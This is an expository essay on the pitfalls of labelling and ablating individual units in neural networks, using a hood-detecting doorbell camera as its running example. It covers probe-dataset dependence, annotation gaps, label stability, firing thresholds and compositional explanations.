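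The explanation that other units carry the same information also has to be tested, since otherwise it could excuse any failed ablation. *Much Easier Said Than Done* found that removing highly selective units produced only small deficits, and only in some cases. That might be due to redundancy, or the units might not matter. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a similar failure in a language model, where removing one readable unit changed the predictions by a negligible amount, less than 0.001 nats. It attributes this to redundancy and recommends removing the feature's direction from the whole layer, which takes the feature out of every unit that carries it. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports a successful group test. Silencing whole sets of face-selective units tended to reduce recognition most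 for the categories that had activated those units most strongly, with a correlation of −0.61.

### How ablation can mislead

Removing a group of units does not always deal with redundancy, because other parts of the network may respond to the removal. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied cases in which later components make up for a missing one during the same computation, so the measured effect of the ablation is smaller than the component's ordinary contribution. Ablation can usually still identify the important components, because a few matter far more than the rest, but it may misclassify borderline ones.

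*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for these backups directly by removing a known set of components and checking which of the remaining ones have become important. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) adds that complete removal shows the effect at only one level of suppression. It cannot distinguish a backup that switches on when the original fails from a component that was always counteracting the original in proportion to it. Turning the unit down in stages would help. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), which tests claims that a small set of neurons causes language models to make things up, multiplies the neurons' activations by 0, 1 and 2. It also treats the claim as doubtful if more than about 30% of them have a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set.

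Redundancy makes a unit look less important than it is, but ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance by putting the network into a state that never occurs naturally. In a layer with two units, for example, every ordinary picture might give a pair of activations within a distance of 1 from the point (3, 3). Setting the first activation to zero then produces a state at least 2 away from anything the later layers normally receive. If the alerts change, the unusual state might be the cause.

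The alternatives to zero include the unit's average activation (mean ablation) and its activation on some other input (resample ablation). *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes resampling as probably the most principled choice, because the substituted values occur naturally. However, their combination with the other units' values might not occur naturally. In the example, (4, 3) and (3, 4) are both ordinary states, but taking the 4 from each gives (4, 4), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swaps of this kind will eventually leave the normal range for almost any shape the ordinary states might form. They also found such departures in three widely used intervention methods.

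Many of these departures are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others activate pathways the model doesn't normally use, and these can produce the output the researcher hoped for. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network, nobody knows independently which interventions succeeded for the right reason.

An auditor can at least repeat the test with different replacement values, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does with zero and the mean. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that setting units to zero did less damage than setting them to their mean in convolutional networks trained on small images. This may be because zero is an ordinary output for a unit with a ReLU. When the unit is a feature of a sparse autoencoder, the test also has to account for the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of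 the layer's activity. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore compares the edited reconstruction with an unedited one, so that reconstruction error isn't counted as an effect of the feature.

A third difficulty is that ablation may cause damage unrelated to the concept. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits, so the immediate disruption is poor evidence of what the region itself does.

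The problem is more direct in a polysemantic unit, where ablation removes every signal at once. Even a unit with a precise label has this problem at lower activations, because the label describes only the top 0.5% or 1% of the unit's activations and ablation removes all of them. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes zeroing a unit only when its activation falls in the range associated with the concept. The paper's ideal edit changes the model's answer for every example of the concept and for no other examples.

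*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes neurons in a Sudoku-solving model that seemed to commit it to filling a particular cell when only one digit was still possible there. The experiment used 1,000 boards with two such cells and replaced the activations of one cell's neurons with their averages. The probability of the correct digit in that cell fell by 0.59, while the model's preference for the correct digit in the other cell barely changed. Both cells were on the same board in the same run, so general damage to the model cannot explain the difference. Few audits will allow such a clean comparison, but it is a good example to follow.

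### The result an auditor would need

Several recent methods test whether a label predicts a unit's effect on outputs. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) amplifies a language model's feature and checks whether the description fits the resulting text better than text produced by amplifying another feature. *FADE* (2025) measures how much more often the model writes about the concept as the feature's activation changes. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, describes output tests as the most rigorous kind. These tests improve on matching alone, but amplification shows what a feature can do when forced up, which may differ from what it ordinarily does. An auditor also needs to measure the decision at issue, which for the doorbell is the alert.

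The claim that the software uses hoods has two links, from the hood to the units and from the units to the alert. *LINE* (2026) tests the first link by using an image generator to erase the labelled object from a picture, leaving the rest of the scene in place, and checking whether the unit's activation falls. Ablation tests the second. An auditor could test both on pairs of pictures that show the same visitor with the hood up and down. With invented figures, a convincing result for six units labelled "hood" might be:

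| Units removed | Alerts, hood up | Alerts, hood down | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Six labelled "hood" | 14% | 10% | 4 points |
| Six others, equally active | 39% | 10% | 29 points |

The top row shows that hoods affect the alerts, which the auditor could learn without looking inside the model. The middle row shows that most of this effect passes through the labelled units, and the bottom row shows that removing just any six active units would not have had the same result. The unchanged 10% also matters, because if both alert rates had dropped to 3%, the difference might have disappeared only because the ablation had damaged the alarm.

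An auditor should write "the model uses this concept" only if she chose the units by their labels, predicted which output would change and by how much, and ran the test on pictures she hadn't used to choose the units. The result should hold when she changes the replacement value and when she removes only the activations above the firing threshold, since those are the ones the label describes. If the effect appears only when all six units are removed, her claim should be about the six together.

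She also needs annotations for other features the units might detect. Pulling up a hood usually puts the face in shadow, so six units that detect shadowed faces could produce every number in the table. To rule this out, she would need pictures of bareheaded visitors with shadowed faces, with the shadows annotated.

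## One scene classifier labelled with two annotated datasets

An auditor's labels depend on her probe dataset as well as on the network. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the dataset matters by changing it while keeping the network fixed. They used the 2017 procedure to label the units of a ResNet18 that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene, once with the ADE20k dataset (19,733 pictures) and once with Pascal (10,103 pictures). Both datasets are parts of Broden and have annotations for objects and their parts.

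### The same units, two sets of labels

In the network's penultimate layer, 123 units reached the pass mark of 0.04 with both datasets. Six of them show the range of results:

| Unit | Label from ADE20k | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| 454 | car | 0.218 | car | 0.156 |
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
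| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | television | 0.086 |

In their main text, Ramaswamy and colleagues report that 60 of the 123 units (49%) received very different labels. In their supplement, they report 69 (56%). The counts may differ because deciding which labels are similar takes judgment, and in the main text the researchers treat "runway" and "airplane" as similar. Only 24 units have exactly the same word in both columns of the full list, but many of the mismatches are trivial, such as "plane" and "airplane". On either published count, an auditor who picked the other dataset would have given about half the units very different labels.

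The true disagreement may be larger, because the 123 units exclude any that passed with one dataset and failed with the other. Whether an auditor reported a label for such a unit would depend on which dataset they used.

Seven units have the ADE20k label "pool table", but their Pascal labels are airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and television. Someone with only the ADE20k results might draw the unlikely conclusion that seven of the scene classifier's units specialise in pool tables.

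When the two datasets give a unit different labels, the labels' scores are not comparable because they come from different pictures. Unit 239's higher score for horses is therefore not enough to call it a horse detector. A better test would be to run the unit on pictures in which annotators have marked both horses and pool tables.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar dependence on the dataset when they tested concept activation vectors, which are weighted combinations of units fitted to separate pictures with a concept from pictures without it. They fitted vectors for 32 reasonably common concepts on each dataset. On the dataset a vector came from, a picture with the concept outranked a picture without it about 92% of the time for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means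 a right angle. This low similarity doesn't establish that the two vectors detect different things, because a layer with hundreds of correlated units usually has many directions that separate the same pictures. Testing each vector on the other dataset's pictures would show whether they do.

### Why the labels changed

One likely reason is that the datasets contain different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Suppose an auditor tests a unit on 10,000 pictures from each dataset, and in each set it fires on every picture with a dog and on 1,500 without one. The Pascal set would have 1,200 dog pictures, so the IoU would be 1,200/2,700, or 0.44. The ADE20k set would have 50, for an IoU of 50/1,550, or 0.03. The unit fires on every dog picture in both sets but gets the label "dog" only with Pascal.

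Pictures of the same category also differ between the datasets. Pascal's bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room in view, while ADE20k's show the whole room. These differences affect explanations of the network's decisions as well as labels for its units. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a simple formula that predicts the network's output from the marked concepts. For "hockey arena", the formula relied on grandstands, goals and ice rinks with ADE20k, and on playthings and roads with Pascal.

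Another possible explanation is that the units are polysemantic. If unit 239 fires for both pool tables and horses, both labels are correct, and each dataset has revealed only one of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked the 69 units in their supplement and found that only 7 reached the pass mark of 0.04 for both concepts. They conclude that polysemantic units explain few of the changes.

That conclusion may be too strong. The unit in the dog example responds to dogs but scores only 0.03 when dogs are rare. If horses are similarly rare in ADE20k, a unit that fires for horses and pool tables would fail the check in the same way. Some of the other 62 units could therefore be polysemantic, and testing this would require a dataset with many examples of both concepts.

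### Concepts that are harder to learn than scenes

A label such as "toilet" on a unit in a scene classifier suggests that the network detects toilets and then uses them to recognise bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this explanation requires toilets to be easier to learn than bathrooms. To test this, they trained a simple classifier for each Broden concept on the features of an existing network. They scored each classifier by how well it ranked pictures with the concept above the rest, and adjusted the scores as though every concept and every scene were equally common.

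The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. The gap was wider in a dataset of birds, with scores of 2.3% for concepts such as colours and shapes and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that another method used to explain it were all harder to learn: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they explain.

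The comparison somewhat disadvantages the concepts. The scene scores come from a network trained to recognise those scenes, whereas each concept got only a simple classifier on features learned for another purpose. Some concepts also had little more than ten example pictures. Using features from a scene-trained network made no significant difference, which answers the objection about features but not the one about the number of examples. A small object such as a tap is also hard to detect from a summary of the whole picture.

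A network can use toilets to recognise bathrooms without detecting toilets well. A unit that finds only 40% of toilets, with few false alarms, still provides good evidence of a bathroom. Low learnability is therefore a poor reason to reject a label that has passed an ablation test. It is a much better reason to distrust a search that found nothing, because if a purpose-built classifier can't learn a concept from the annotations, a search for labelled units will probably miss it too.

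### Missing, rare and half-marked concepts

Annotations can fail to cover a concept adequately because it is not on the list of annotated concepts, because it has too few examples, or because annotators marked only some of its instances. These problems have different effects and need different fixes.

A unit whose concept is missing from the list may get the label of a related concept. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, describe a unit in a scene classifier that seems to respond to shops or shop windows. ADE20k has no label for either, and the unit was labelled "trade name". When they added the missing concepts, the new explanation matched the unit's firing better. Likewise, an auditor whose list includes "jacket" but not "hood" could conclude that a unit detects jackets and never learn that the software reacts to hoods.

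With a rare concept, the label exists but the score is unreliable. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far a measured score can be from the score that an unlimited supply of similar pictures would give. If a concept appears in $n$ pictures drawn at random, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured recall is within

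$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true recall. ADE20k's base rate for dogs implies about 99 dog pictures, and Pascal's implies about 1,212. At 95% confidence, the margin is 14 percentage points for ADE20k and 4 for Pascal. For a concept with ten pictures, the minimum in Broden, it is 43 points.

Searching through many concepts widens the margin, because it has to hold for all of them at once. With 1,197 concepts, dividing $\delta$ by 1,197 raises the margin for a ten-picture concept to 73 points, which is almost useless for a quantity that runs from 0 to 100. These are worst-case margins, and the actual error will usually be smaller. The only real way to reduce the margin is to add pictures of the rare concept, and halving it takes four times as many.

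Partial marking lowers the score of a unit that is working properly. Suppose 200 pictures show a raised hood, annotators marked 100 of them, and a perfect detector fires on exactly the 200. The unit and the annotators overlap on 100 pictures, and at least one of them picks out 200:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{100}{200} = 0.5$$

The unit's measured recall is 100%, but its measured precision is 50%, even though every firing is correct. In general, a perfect detector's IoU equals the share of instances that annotators marked.

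Most labelled units match their concepts far from perfectly, so a smaller drop in IoU would remove their labels. A unit might fire on 1,000 pictures, 114 of which are among the 1,000 that show the concept. Its IoU would be 114/1,886, or 0.06. If annotators had marked only a random half of the concept's pictures, the expected IoU would be 57/1,443, or just under 0.04, and the unit would lose its label.

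Annotators don't miss things at random, though, and this can reverse the ranking of two units. Suppose the 100 marked hoods are all in daylight and the 100 unmarked ones are all at night. The procedure would then rank a unit that fires only on hoods in daylight above the perfect detector, with a score of 1.0 against 0.5.

People miss a lot when they have many concepts to look for. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked paid online workers to say which concepts on a list appeared in a picture. The workers recognised 71.7% of the concepts present when the list had 8 concepts, and 56.8% when it had 32. They had little training, so professional annotators would probably do better, but labelling a dataset with hundreds of concepts is also harder.

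Any of these failures can leave a perfect detector without its label, so a missing label cannot show that a concept is absent from the model. The concept may also be spread over several units. To check whether her search could have succeeded, the auditor could train her own hood detector on other pictures and score its output against the annotations as if it were a unit. If it scores below the pass mark, the search could not have found a hood unit of that quality. If it scores 0.6, the fact that none of the network's units reached 0.04 is at least informative about single units.

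### How stable the labels are

Small changes to the pictures can change the labels even when the dataset stays the same. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added random noise to the probe pictures for a VGG-16 scene classifier. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 5 of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness). People can't see the difference, but the noise changed the labels of up to 28% of units in the deeper layers.

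That figure is for MILAN, which writes a free description of each unit instead of matching it to annotations. Srivastava and colleagues used an automatic similarity score with an imperfect cut-off to decide when two descriptions differed in meaning. The same noise changed about 6% of annotation-matched labels in the last convolutional layer. Raising the standard deviation to 0.05 changed about 18%, compared with 42% for MILAN. Annotation matching is clearly more robust here, but 6% is still a lot if an audit depends on one unit. Srivastava and colleagues also show that whoever supplies the probe data can deliberately alter the labels.

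Yan and colleagues tested a different kind of stability, using resampling. They drew 100 new datasets from the original probe dataset, each of the same size, so that some pictures appeared several times and others dropped out. They then labelled every unit 100 times and recorded how often its most frequent label came up:

| Network | Average frequency of the top label | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
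|---|---:|---:|
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ConvNeXt | 27.8% | 6.99 |

The result for ConvNeXt is very poor, with about seven candidate labels for a typical unit and none dominant. Godfrey and colleagues also found few labelled units in ConvNeXt and no special role for single units, so many of its scores may be low and nearly tied. Yan and colleagues propose reporting a set of likely labels for each unit instead of one. That would be more honest for ConvNeXt, but an auditor could do little with a unit that has seven possible labels.

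A stable label can still be wrong. Every resample of ADE20k has roughly the same small share of dogs and the same list of concepts, so unit 239 could be labelled "pool table" in all 100 runs and still become "horse" with Pascal. Yan and colleagues prove a guarantee for their sets of labels, but it assumes that the right concept is on the list and beats every other concept by a clear margin. Resampling is an easy way to catch labels that depend on a few pictures, but it can't detect a gap in the annotations.

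Entirely new pictures are a harder test of a label. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) used pictures from Google Images and counted a label as confirmed if the unit activated on at least 80% of the pictures of its concept. Of 64 units, 32 had confirmed labels when the labels came from the SUN2012 dataset, compared with 19 when they came from ADE20k. The two datasets were used with different networks, so the gap can't be attributed to the annotations alone. The confirmation standard is also generous. A unit confirmed as "snowy mountain" activated on 95% of pictures of snowy mountains, but also on 53% of other pictures.

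*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make pictures of each label. In the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, pictures of labels from the 2017 procedure activated the labelled units 45% of the time on average, compared with about 86% for labels from the paper's own method. That method uses this kind of test to discard bad labels, which partly explains its high score. The 45% is more useful to an auditor because it suggests that many labels that fit Broden do not hold for new pictures, although some of the failures may come from the generator drawing a concept badly.

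### Better pictures and better annotations

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. La Rosa and Gilpin labelled the units of a network trained to tell bird species apart with ADE20k, which is mostly scenes. One explanation was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, about as high as the best showcase unit from 2017, so a high score doesn't show that the pictures are suitable. On average, people rated the relevance of the ADE20k explanations to the bird task at 1.51 out of 5, compared with 4.30 when La Rosa and Gilpin used bird pictures and bird concepts instead.

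As a rough measure of how closely each probe dataset resembles the scene classifier's training data, Ramaswamy and colleagues reset the classifier's last layer and retrained it on that dataset to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of them with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so neither dataset captures everything the classifier does. The same procedure gave 89.3% for a bird classifier and test pictures from its own dataset. ADE20k has almost twice as many pictures as Pascal, which may account for part of its advantage.

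Training pictures are suited to studying what a network has learned, but a claim about deployment needs pictures from real doorsteps, where the concept may be rare. With the summer's 50 hooded visitors in 10,000, an auditor's margin on recall is 19 points. She can collect extra pictures of hooded visitors at real doorsteps to measure recall, then use the ordinary sample to measure how often the unit fires on everyone else. Using the true base rate, she can combine the two measurements to estimate precision.

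Purpose-made annotations can fix all three coverage failures, but they cost money. The auditor can add hoods, umbrellas and shadowed faces to the list, collect enough examples of each, and have them marked carefully. To estimate how complete the marking is, she can have two people work independently. Suppose one marks 80 hoods, the other marks 75, and they agree on 60. The first person found 60 of the second person's 75, or 80%. This suggests that the first person's 80 hoods are about 80% of the total, which would be about 100. The estimate will be too low if both people miss the same dark pictures, so she should repeat it separately for day and night.

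Segmentation models, which outline objects in pictures automatically, are much cheaper than human annotators. Newer "open vocabulary" models accept any list of concepts the user types. La Rosa and Gilpin compared one of these with human annotators on ADE20k, using a scene classifier with 512 units. They divided each unit's activations into five ranges and described each range with up to three concepts. The average scores were similar. In the highest range, for instance, the mean IoU was 0.070 with human annotations and 0.079 with the model's.

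The labels agreed much less than the scores. From the lowest range of activations to the highest, the two methods shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their concepts. Agreement was weakest in the highest range, which auditors usually care about most. Some differences are harmless, such as "CD player" against "video player". Others are errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. 19% of the concepts were mismatches between things that rarely or never appeared together in the pictures that activated the unit. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute these mismatches to gaps in the concept list, which affect both methods.

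A segmentation model can fill gaps in a short list of concepts only if somebody thinks of the missing ones, and it can mark thousands of examples of a rare concept only if the pictures contain them. It may also make the same mistakes as the network under audit. If both networks learned from similar photographs and both confuse umbrellas with hoods, the unit's false firings will match the model's false marks, and the IoU will be high. An auditor who uses machine-made masks should have people check a sample of them, especially in the pictures where the unit fires most strongly.

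## One network read at different firing thresholds

The firing threshold can change a unit's label even when the network, the pictures and the annotations stay the same. In the 2017 procedure, a unit fires on the top 0.5% of its activations and counts as a detector if its best IoU is above 0.04. The meaning of a 0.04 score depends on how common the concept is and how often the unit fires.

### What the usual settings mean

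Say that a unit fires on a share $q$ of all pixels and that a concept covers a share $p$. Their overlap can be no larger than the smaller share, and their union can be no smaller than the larger one, so

$$\text{IoU} \leq \frac{\min(p,q)}{\max(p,q)}$$

If $q$ is 0.5%, a concept that covers more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of the pixels cannot reach 0.04, however well the unit detects it.

If the unit's firing has nothing to do with the concept, the expected overlap is $pq$, which gives a score of about

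$$\text{IoU}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

This is never more than $q$. At the usual threshold, chance therefore gives at most 0.005 on average, and the pass mark of 0.04 is at least eight times that. Freiesleben found no justification for the 0.04. This gap justifies it only in part, because the best of more than a thousand chance matches will score well above the average, especially among rare concepts.

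Precision and recall also follow from $p$, $q$ and the IoU. The overlap is $\text{IoU} \times (p+q)/(1+\text{IoU})$. Dividing it by $q$ gives the precision, and dividing it by $p$ gives the recall. For a unit that fires on 0.5% of pixels:

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | IoU by chance | Precision at an IoU of 0.04 | Recall at an IoU of 0.04 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
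| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.0008 | 5% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 8% | 8% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.0046 | 42% | 4% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.0048 | 100% | 4% |

A unit that is nearly always wrong when it fires can therefore have the same IoU as one that is never wrong but misses almost all of its concept. An auditor can't distinguish them by IoU alone, but she can easily measure how much of the dataset each concept covers.

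She should also measure $q$ on the pictures used for each score, which are only those with annotations in the concept's category. A unit that fires on 0.5% of all pixels might fire on 2% of the pixels in pictures with object annotations. A concept that covers 12.5% of those pixels could then score up to 0.16.

The pass mark loses its meaning if the auditor lowers the firing threshold without changing the pass mark too. When a unit fires on 20% of the pixels, a concept that covers 5% of them will score about 0.04 by chance.

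### Formulas instead of single words

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe a unit in a ResNet-18 scene classifier whose best single label is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rises to 0.12 when the label can combine three concepts, and to 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept label joins bullrings, pitches, tennis courts and other sports grounds with OR, and excludes football fields and railings. The unit seems to respond to sports fields in general, so "bullring" alone would mislead an auditor.

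Mu and Andreas label units with compositional explanations, which are formulas that join annotated concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The program scores each formula like any other label, using the pixels where the formula is true. There are about 12 billion ways to chain three different concepts from their set of 1,105 (counting equivalent formulas separately), too many to try, so they use a beam search. It keeps the ten best formulas, extends each with every concept, and again keeps the best ten. Over all 512 units in the layer, the mean IoU rises from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten.

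Some of this rise is automatic. The search can always keep the shorter formula, so allowing longer ones cannot lower the best score it has found. A low score is also very easy to improve. Take a unit whose firing overlaps its label on $I$ pixels, with a union of $U$ pixels. Adding a separate concept with OR brings in $a$ pixels where the unit fires and $b$ where it doesn't, so the score rises whenever

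$$\frac{I+a}{U+b} > \frac{I}{U}, \quad \text{that is, whenever} \quad \frac{a}{b} > \frac{I}{U}$$

If the IoU is 0.05, the unit has to fire on only about 5% of the new concept's area for the longer formula to score higher.

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, confirm that IoU nearly always favours longer formulas, with three-concept formulas scoring higher than single concepts on 99.8% of the ResNet-18 units. They propose instead measuring the share of pictures matching the label in which the unit fires somewhere on the matching area. By this measure, the single concept scores higher for 56% of the units.

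However, their measure has the opposite bias, because it ignores firings on anything the label doesn't cover. "Bullring" would get a perfect score if the unit fired in every bullring, no matter how many tennis courts it also fired on. I think it would be fairer to score both labels on new pictures, where a formula that fitted by luck should lose its advantage. An auditor who uses formulas also needs a minimum score higher than 0.04, and could find one by running the same search on shuffled annotations.

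The search method can also affect the label. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU among those up to a fixed length. They compared it with beam search on 50 units from each of three scene classifiers, using Broden's annotations and formulas of up to three concepts. Beam search returned a different formula for 9% of the units in ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet.

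The improvements in score are small, but some are right around the pass mark. For the affected DenseNet units, the average IoU rises from 0.039 to 0.041. In one example, beam search chose "(table OR sink) AND white", with a score of 0.036, while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with 0.040. The best formula includes sinks of every colour, so its meaning also differs.

Beam search also produced the formula "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. Nobody has tested this, because the dataset has no such pictures. An auditor should check that the dataset contains pictures that could prove each part of a formula wrong.

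The guaranteed search took about an hour and a half per unit on Broden, so it is best suited to the few units an audit depends on. It also optimises only the formula, so somebody still has to choose which activations count as firing.

### Five ranges in one network

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, looked at the activations that the usual threshold leaves out. They used a ResNet18 scene classifier and the ADE20k annotations. For each unit, they sorted all the non-zero activations into five ranges with K-means, an algorithm that groups similar values. They then searched for the best formula of up to three concepts in each range, counting the unit as firing only where its activation fell within that range. The averages were:

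| Activations that count as firing | Kind of label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top 0.5% | One concept | 14% | 15% | 0.05 |
| Top 0.5% | Formula | 15% | 18% | 0.08 |
| Range 5 (highest) | Formula | 22% | 18% | 0.09 |
| Range 4 | Formula | 25% | 15% | 0.10 |
| Range 3 | Formula | 33% | 16% | 0.12 |
| Range 2 | Formula | 49% | 18% | 0.15 |
| Range 1 (lowest) | Formula | 54% | 34% | 0.27 |

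The top row shows that the single-word labels of the standard procedure fit poorly on average. The concept in a unit's label is absent from 86% of the area where the unit fires, and the unit misses 85% of the area that does show it. The labels vary widely, with standard deviations of 17 percentage points for precision and 15 for recall, so some are much better than this.

The rest of the table misleadingly suggests that labels get better as activations get weaker. In the lowest range, most labels are unions of colours and very general concepts, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and a few of them recur across the whole layer. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, they got labels of this kind in all five ranges. They call these default labels, because the search converges on them when activations are random. In the trained ResNet18, 93% of units had a default label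 in the lowest range, 37% in the second, 1% in the third and none in the top two.

The chance formula explains why the default labels score so well. The chance score rises with both $p$ and $q$, so the highest-scoring label for a unit that fires at random is the formula that covers the most pixels, and three common colours cover many. If a unit fired at random on 34% of the pixels, a formula that covered 54% of them would score about 0.26, close to the average of 0.27 in the lowest range. An auditor who applied the pass mark of 0.04 in that range would pass nearly every unit without good reason.

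The default label also depends on the annotations. La Rosa and Gilpin compared human and machine-made masks for the same network and found that the search defaulted to "building" with the human masks and to "person" with the machine-made ones.

Default labels can also fall outside the lowest range. La Rosa and colleagues tested a DenseNet161 layer without a ReLU, where activations can be negative and those near zero fall in the middle. In that layer, 95% of units had a default label in the third range, compared with 5% in the lowest and 5% in the highest. An auditor can find the default labels for her network by running the search on an untrained copy, with the same annotations and ranges. She should give no weight to a label that also appears in the untrained copy.

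Outside the default ranges, some units respond to narrower versions of one concept as their activations rise. Unit 455 responds to streets throughout, in increasingly specific settings. Other units respond to different concepts at different activation levels, such as unit 368, which matches windmills, closets and amusement parks.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged 31% of them polysemantic at the usual threshold. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units across all five ranges and put the share at about 85%, though they warn that the count is subjective. The two figures are also hard to compare because Mu and Andreas allowed formulas of up to ten concepts, while La Rosa and colleagues allowed only three and used a stricter test, which counted a unit as polysemantic unless its labels in all five ranges were related.

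Checking five ranges instead of one would by itself greatly raise the share of units with an unrelated label. If a unit had a 31% chance of an unrelated label in each range, and the ranges were independent, then $1 - 0.69^5$, or 84%, of units would have at least one. The ranges of a real unit are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it means the 85% is not evidence that weak activations are more mixed than strong ones. The 85% does suggest that the label from the top 0.5% is often a poor description of the unit as a whole.

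### Should the threshold be high?

The main argument for a high threshold is that strong firing is more specific. La Rosa and colleagues lowered the threshold for 100 units in steps, from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%, and found that object labels became less common and colour labels more common. A label such as "car" is more useful to an auditor than "grey". A high threshold also keeps the chance score low, so even a modest IoU is informative.

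La Rosa and colleagues argue that the labels change from objects to colours because the units respond to different things at different activation levels, not simply because the firing area is larger. They note that colours and objects have similar average areas. This may be the wrong comparison, because IoU adds up areas over many pictures, and a typical colour appears in far more of Broden's pictures than a typical object. A colour can therefore cover far more pixels in total even if its patches are no bigger. Their better evidence is that the lowest and highest activations gave different mixes of labels even when the ranges contained equal shares of the activations, which the size of the firing area can't explain.

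A high threshold leaves most of a unit's activity undescribed, and the network may use that activity. La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in each range and counted how often the network changed its prediction. Masking the top 0.5% changed 12.9% of predictions. Masking any one of the five ranges changed between 9.7% and 13.8%, and the lowest range had the smallest effect. These figures may be too high, because masking can put a network into states it never normally enters, but they don't support the idea that only the strongest activations matter.

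Moderate activations can also reveal associations that the strongest ones do not. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024) examines inputs that moderately activate a classifier's output units. On a synthetic dataset, these inputs showed associations in the layer below that were not evident from the inputs with the highest activations. The paper suggests using the method to look for confounding concepts, which is close to the aim of an auditor worried about discrimination.

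A high threshold can badly mislead an auditor of the doorbell camera. A unit might output 9 for each of 500 hooded visitors, 4 for each of 2,000 visitors with umbrellas, and 0 for the remaining 7,500. The software sends an alert whenever the output is above 3, so 80% of the alerts are for visitors with umbrellas. But if the auditor sets the firing threshold at 5, the unit fires on all the hooded visitors and no others, and the label "hood" has an IoU of 1.

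The right threshold therefore depends on the claim. An auditor can use a high threshold to show that the network contains a hood detector, because only the unit's strongest activations need to pick out hoods. But to show that the software sends alerts because of hoods, she has to account for every activation that can cause an alert, so in this example her threshold should be 3.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

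Many methods set the threshold by convention. Ji and colleagues, for example, still use a preset cutoff to select strongly activating pictures. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) counts a sound clip as a positive example if it activates a unit to more than 60% of the unit's maximum, and as a negative example if it stays below 20%. The paper describes such cutoffs as heuristic.

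One extreme clip can move a cutoff based on the maximum. If a new clip doubled the maximum, the cutoff for positive examples would rise to 120% of the old maximum, and the new clip would be the only positive example left. Leaving out the clips between the two cutoffs also removes the hardest cases, which tends to make the label look more accurate than it is.

A threshold based on a percentage of inputs has a different problem because it changes with the dataset. Suppose an auditor sets the hood unit to fire on the top 4% of 10,000 pictures. If she recalculates the threshold on 10,000 summer pictures, only 50 of which show hoods, the unit will again fire on 400 pictures, and its precision can be no higher than 12.5% even if it detects hoods perfectly. She should calculate the threshold once, on pictures set aside for the purpose, and use that activation level in every later test.

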